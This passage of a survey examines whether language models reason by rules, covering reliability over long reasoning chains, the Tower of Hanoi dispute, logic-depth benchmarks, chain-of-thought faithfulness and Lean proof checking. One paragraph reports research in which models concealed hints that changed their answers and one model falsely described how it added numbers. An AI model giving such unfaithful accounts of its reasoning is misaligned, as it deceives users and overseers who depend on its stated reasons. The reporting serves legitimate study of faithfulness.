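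Mixing problems of different lengths also overcomes the limit. As the model learns the short problems, it occasionally solves slightly longer ones, and these successes provide the training signal for the next length. Progress is steady when each length is only a moderate multiple of the one before, but when the gaps are large, the model stops improving for a while and then improves suddenly. Experiments on multiplication showed the same difference between evenly spaced and widely spaced digit counts.

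The theory is about using known steps better, because the researchers gave the model those steps in advance. It also assumes that steps in the wrong order almost never produce the right final result. That is reasonable when there are thousands of possible results, but false for a yes-or-no question in logic, where a random answer earns a reward half the time. A proof checker would make the assumption hold, because it rewards only valid derivations. DELTA adds another condition, because the puzzles about binary numbers didn't help even though they were no harder than those about patterns.

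### Learning a method and then abandoning it

Even if training teaches a good method, the model may not use it on harder problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model a function and its output and asked for several inputs that produce that output. Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 320. Working backwards shows that the first digit is 3 or 8, the second 2 or 7, and the third 0 or 5. Narrowing down the first digit alone reduces 1,000 possible inputs to 200, whereas trying whole numbers one after another excludes only one at a time.

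Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 18 such functions. On six new functions, with problems the same size as those in training, the model answered about 90% of problems correctly and reasoned backwards in 85% of its answers. When the outputs were longer, or the functions changed the length of their input, it reasoned backwards in fewer than half of its answers. Most of its failures came from listing possibilities until it ran out of space. It got 6% of problems right on functions that changed the input's length.

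When half the training problems used functions with exactly one possible input for each output, the model reasoned backwards almost twice as often on the harder tests and was much more accurate on them. Its accuracy on ordinary problems stayed about the same. These training problems are less like the test, which asks for several answers, and are not clearly harder, but they make each backward step certain.

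The model had the better method in both cases, so it improved by using that method better rather than by learning a new procedure. This also makes rule learning harder to test, because a model that fails on longer problems may have learned the rule but used a worse method. One weakness is that another language model classified the answers, and it counted anything other than pure guessing as reasoning backwards.

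### New attention heads and old ones

If training adds a procedure, the model's circuits should change. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared circuits before and after training in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, mostly on competition mathematics. They call an attention head "emergent" if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the base model's.

Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions added many emergent heads, and most of them lasted until the end of training. Distillation also added many, though about two thirds of the attention heads in the original circuit remained active. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added only a few, which appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly improves how the model uses existing pathways. This fits the contrast Yue and colleagues draw between reinforcement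 learning and distillation.

The ablations only partly support this. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, switching off emergent heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. It lowered the 2025 score by three problems. But in the version with 7 billion parameters, the same kind of ablation raised the 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. These heads may therefore be unnecessary in the larger model, or even hurt its performance.

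Some emergent heads may produce a style of writing and have little to do with inference. Park and colleagues found the heads by comparing how each model begins its answers, and trained models often begin with phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem".

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning leaves much of a model's internals unchanged. It reports that arithmetic improved because the model's output probabilities changed, while its internal representations of arithmetic errors stayed much the same. Neither study examined a model that went from no success to complete success. For DELTA, Sun and colleagues report how often the model's programs worked, which does not show whether a new circuit formed during the 450 steps before the jump.

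## How reliable is inference when a model writes out its steps?

A transformer that writes out its steps can in principle apply definite clauses to any depth, but it may get any step wrong. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets $n$ steps in a row right with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, the probability of 100 correct steps is about 37%. Raising that probability to 99% requires an accuracy of about 99.99% per step.

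Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate the longest chain that a model completes with probability $s$:

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Longest chain completed half the time | Longest chain completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

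An improvement from 99% to 99.9% barely shows on a test of single steps, but it makes the chain ten times as long.

### Errors that are not independent

The formula assumes errors are independent and the model never corrects one. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its problems and is 98% accurate per step on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it correctly completes 57% of 100-step chains instead of the 37% the formula predicts. If instead every chain contains 99 steps that the model always gets right and one that it always gets wrong, the average is again 99%, but the model never completes a chain correctly.

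Self-correction can help a lot. If a model with a 1% error rate repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and it completes 90% of the chains. But a model can also replace a correct step with a wrong one. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, five models reviewed their own answers and made 342 worse and 233 better.

One mistake can also make the next more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. This increase makes it harder to recover from a mistake, but it doesn't lower the probability of a perfect chain, which depends only on the error rates when all earlier steps are correct.

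Sinha and colleagues studied this effect with a simple task. They gave models a list that paired many common words with whole numbers. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was almost always right on the first turn when it answered directly, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs.

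To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors there were, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Adding correctly to a wrong total still counted as correct, so earlier errors would not have affected a model that reliably followed the rule of addition. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they also got worse when it contained mistakes. The researchers suspect that this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and a text with many mistakes is likely to continue with more.

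The effect disappeared in reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers these models could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 could add 2,176, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, the models' accuracies per step would be about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. Addition is easier than deduction in one respect, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, while a step in a proof may need the result of the step before it.

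Later tests give mixed results on how well models follow long procedures. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), average accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower on arithmetic procedures of 95 steps than on those of 5, and models almost never recovered after a wrong first answer. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model carried out MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a short code through a long series of dependent operations. In the strictest version, a second language model did the elementary calculations, and an ordinary program only checked the values afterwards. So accuracy need not fall to zero on a long task, at least when the model handles one small operation at a time.

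### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that the failures of reasoning models are more fundamental than occasional slips. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles, without tools.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap places along a line in $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. In the fourth puzzle, Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

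Models that answered without long reasoning did as well as or better than reasoning models on the easiest versions of the puzzles. Reasoning models did better on versions of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed almost completely on the hardest. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, four checkers of each colour in Checker Jumping (24 moves), and three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves). As they neared failure, they wrote less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help.

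Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiments measured something other than reasoning. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at most 12 disks. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to avoid a long answer. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones, although there were only a few trials. The test also marked models wrong on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

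The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases from a revised version, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. But River Crossing can be solved with three pairs, and the models mostly failed there too. The objection about length does not explain the failures at eight disks, where the answer takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that models fail well before the limit and suggests that they misjudge how much they can write. But with eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, rather than deciding to stop there.

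The failures also don't look like small errors adding up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If we take that to mean 95%, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%. At that rate it should have solved eight disks about two thirds of the time, but it almost never did. DeepSeek-R1 also failed at eight disks when it always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling was not the cause.

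Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made an error before move 50 with 12. In the shortest solutions, the first 1,023 moves with 12 disks are exactly the moves that solve the puzzle with ten. Claude therefore failed at a sequence of moves that it could produce when the problem was smaller, which is particularly hard to reconcile with the model following a rule.

Lawsen's programs show that models have learned the general method, which is common in textbooks. Sinha and colleagues similarly distinguish planning from execution and attribute the failures to execution. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in *Communications of the ACM*, is sceptical and notes that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with an AI program in 1957, but it concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not count a person's failure for lack of memory as ignorance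 of the rule, but that excuse is weaker for a model that can reread everything it has written.

### Replications and newer models

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each new request from the position reached in the last. The model still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they struggled from four disks onwards and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

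Results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, but had great difficulty with five pairs in a boat that holds three. The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings but needs only one idea, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how hard a problem is.

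With enough outside help, even a small model can solve towers far larger than those in the Apple study. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to solve a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave the model the solution method and asked for each move in a separate request that contained only the current position and the previous move. They threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and collected answers for each move until one had come up three more times than any other.

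If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer reaches a lead of $k$ votes first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect million-move solution is practically zero without voting. Requiring the chosen move to lead by three votes raises that chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. But voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three lowers its accuracy to 23%, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further.

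In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such cases in Checker Jumping. They also gave the models the method, asked for one move per request and allowed no tools. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but they got a few moves wrong more than half the time. The table shows the percentage of 50 runs in which GPT-5.2, set to use little reasoning, solved the whole puzzle.

| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
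|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves needed | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 | 323 |
| One answer per move | 0 | 36 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Voting on each move | 20 | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Voting with lookahead | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

In the last row, whenever the answers for a move disagreed, the model predicted eight moves ahead from the current position and from the previous one. The votes then came from these overlapping predictions, which exposed some mistakes by showing their consequences.

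The third row is strong evidence that the model was using a heuristic. With voting, it solved the puzzle with 14 and 16 checkers of each colour but never with 15. Length can't explain this, because the model saw only one position at a time. Different models also had trouble with different moves, so the difficulty is not in the puzzle itself. But the last row shows that the model could usually work out the right move if it looked further ahead.

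### How deep models can reason in formal logic

Puzzles test whether a model can follow a procedure. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests deduction from rules at increasing depth, which is closer to the definite-clause problems of the earlier sections. Prolog is a programming language whose programs consist largely of definite clauses. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would get half of them right. Models could write up to 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for some Qwen models.

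OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept high accuracy up to depth 16 and declined at depths 20 to 22. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well up to depth 12, got much worse between depths 14 and 16, and was close to chance at depth 22. Several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, approached chance soon after depth 10. A model that could run a Prolog interpreter would be unlikely to fall to chance, so the models presumably did the inference themselves.

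Forward chaining would answer definite-clause questions of this depth with little computation, and each model could write out the steps. The decline therefore shows that even strong models do not apply the rules reliably enough. It is weaker evidence about whether they apply rules at all, since a small error rate per step could also produce a decline.

The depth of reasoning that models can handle is increasing quickly. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tests models on logic problems with words such as "all" and "some", at depths from 4 to 32. GPT-4o's accuracy was close to chance by depth 8, and DeepSeek-V3.1's by depth 20. At depth 28, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these problems with reinforcement learning got 40% right. Of the six larger models in the comparison, which included GPT-5.4-mini and had no such training, only Qwen3.5-397B did as well. The comparison used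 30 problems per depth, so the percentages are rough.

Satisfiability problems require search as well as deduction. Each problem is a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each letter meets all of them. With 25 letters, there are about 34 million choices. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) finds that models' ability to recognise problems with no solution starts to drop sharply at about this size. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than models without long reasoning, but their performance also declined.

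In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), many of the weaker models tended to answer "satisfiable". Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave that answer for 88.3% of the problems that could not be satisfied. The test problems had few conditions for their number of letters, and most problems of that kind can be satisfied. Answering "satisfiable" on that basis is much like answering "yes" in SimpleLogic because there are many rules. To expose such guesses, the test also requires models to give truth values that meet all the conditions, which a program can easily check.

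The strongest result on satisfiability comes from *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), in which GPT-5 Pro solved every problem up to the sixth level of difficulty. Most models began to fail at the third. The same models did much worse on Checker Jumping, although GPT-5 Pro again reached a higher level than the rest before failing.

Failure on large satisfiability problems is weaker evidence that a model relies on a heuristic than failure on definite clauses, because no known method solves all such problems quickly. A high score on an ordinary logic test also means little by itself. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that many natural-language tests cover only weak fragments of logic, and that some contain no proofs and so can't measure reasoning depth.

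### Do the written steps cause the answer?

A correct chain of thought shows that a model applied rules only if the model used those steps to reach its answer. One test is to stop the model from writing the steps. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on was nearly perfect on problems such as deciding which symbol makes up the majority of a long list, and the number of tokens it used rose in proportion to the list's length. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing as the lists grew.

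The written steps were clearly necessary there, but this doesn't prove that they describe how the model found the answer. Theoretical results on padding show that extra tokens give a transformer more computation regardless of their content, so a better test is to change the content of the steps.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes such a test, in which researchers put an error into a model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. In the four-letter problem from the first section, for example, they could change "A and B hold, so C" to "A and B hold, but C does not follow". The model might then wrongly conclude that D does not follow either, or it might correct the mistake. If it gives the right answer without mentioning the mistake, it probably didn't rely on that step.

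Models corrected the error in 27% of the altered continuations. The researchers take any correct final answer as evidence that the written reasoning did not determine the output. That seems too strong when the model corrects itself, because it has to read the faulty step to correct it. A correct answer that follows with no mention of the error is better evidence that the model did not use the written steps. As the paper's title suggests, whether a model relies on its steps depends on the difficulty of the task. It may be able to answer an easy problem without them but need them for a hard one.

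The steps can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular option. When a hint led a model to change its answer, the model often gave other reasons and didn't mention the hint. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly gave a false account of how it added two numbers.

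Models do not always reason better when they write more. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests inference to the best explanation rather than deduction. On long problems, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 27.5% of the time when it answered directly, 85.8% when it wrote three or four steps, and 33.3% when it wrote eight. Longer reasoning may have caused some of the errors, but models also write more about problems they find hard.

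A proof, however, can be judged by a simpler standard than faithfulness. If every written step follows from the premises or earlier steps, so does the conclusion, no matter how the model came up with the steps. Someone still has to check them, because Dziri and colleagues found that when GPT-3 multiplied numbers of a size it hadn't been trained on, most of its correct answers came with mistakes in the written steps.

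### What a proof checker adds

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical proofs. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step is valid under Lean's rules. If a step is invalid, the program rejects the proof instead of accepting a wrong conclusion, and the model can try again.

Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 1% of attempts. With a checker to test each attempt, it has a 63% chance of producing an accepted proof in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. The model has to produce a valid proof only once, whereas voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If the checker works correctly, the system never accepts a faulty proof, although it may fail to find a valid one.

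Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way. It learned to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning, with Lean checking whether each proof was correct. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people translated the problems into Lean by hand.

The largest example so far has been only partly checked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. They came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many proofs, covering about 42% of the main results according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written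 Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports OpenAI's warning that proofs without a Lean version may contain errors.

Errors appeared within a day, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single wrong sign. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the mistake invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean rejects proofs with this kind of error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to correct a proof and others to clarify the statement or its assumptions.

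These figures do not give the model's error rate, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and mathematicians have so far checked few of them. It is also unclear how much the model did alone. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model. If a fair number of the new proofs are correct, the model can produce long valid arguments that it could not have memorised, but it may still make many mistakes and succeed by trying often.

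Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers, which have no negatives. Someone who forgets this can write a theorem that looks right but means something else, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. A statement with contradictory assumptions is even easier to prove, because everything follows from a contradiction. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says of the October release that mathematicians still have to examine the assumptions and significance of a result that Lean has accepted.

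The model can therefore mistranslate a problem into formal language without the proof checker detecting the error. For example, when a model in the syllogism competition misread a double negative, a proof checker would have accepted the inferences the model drew from its misreading.
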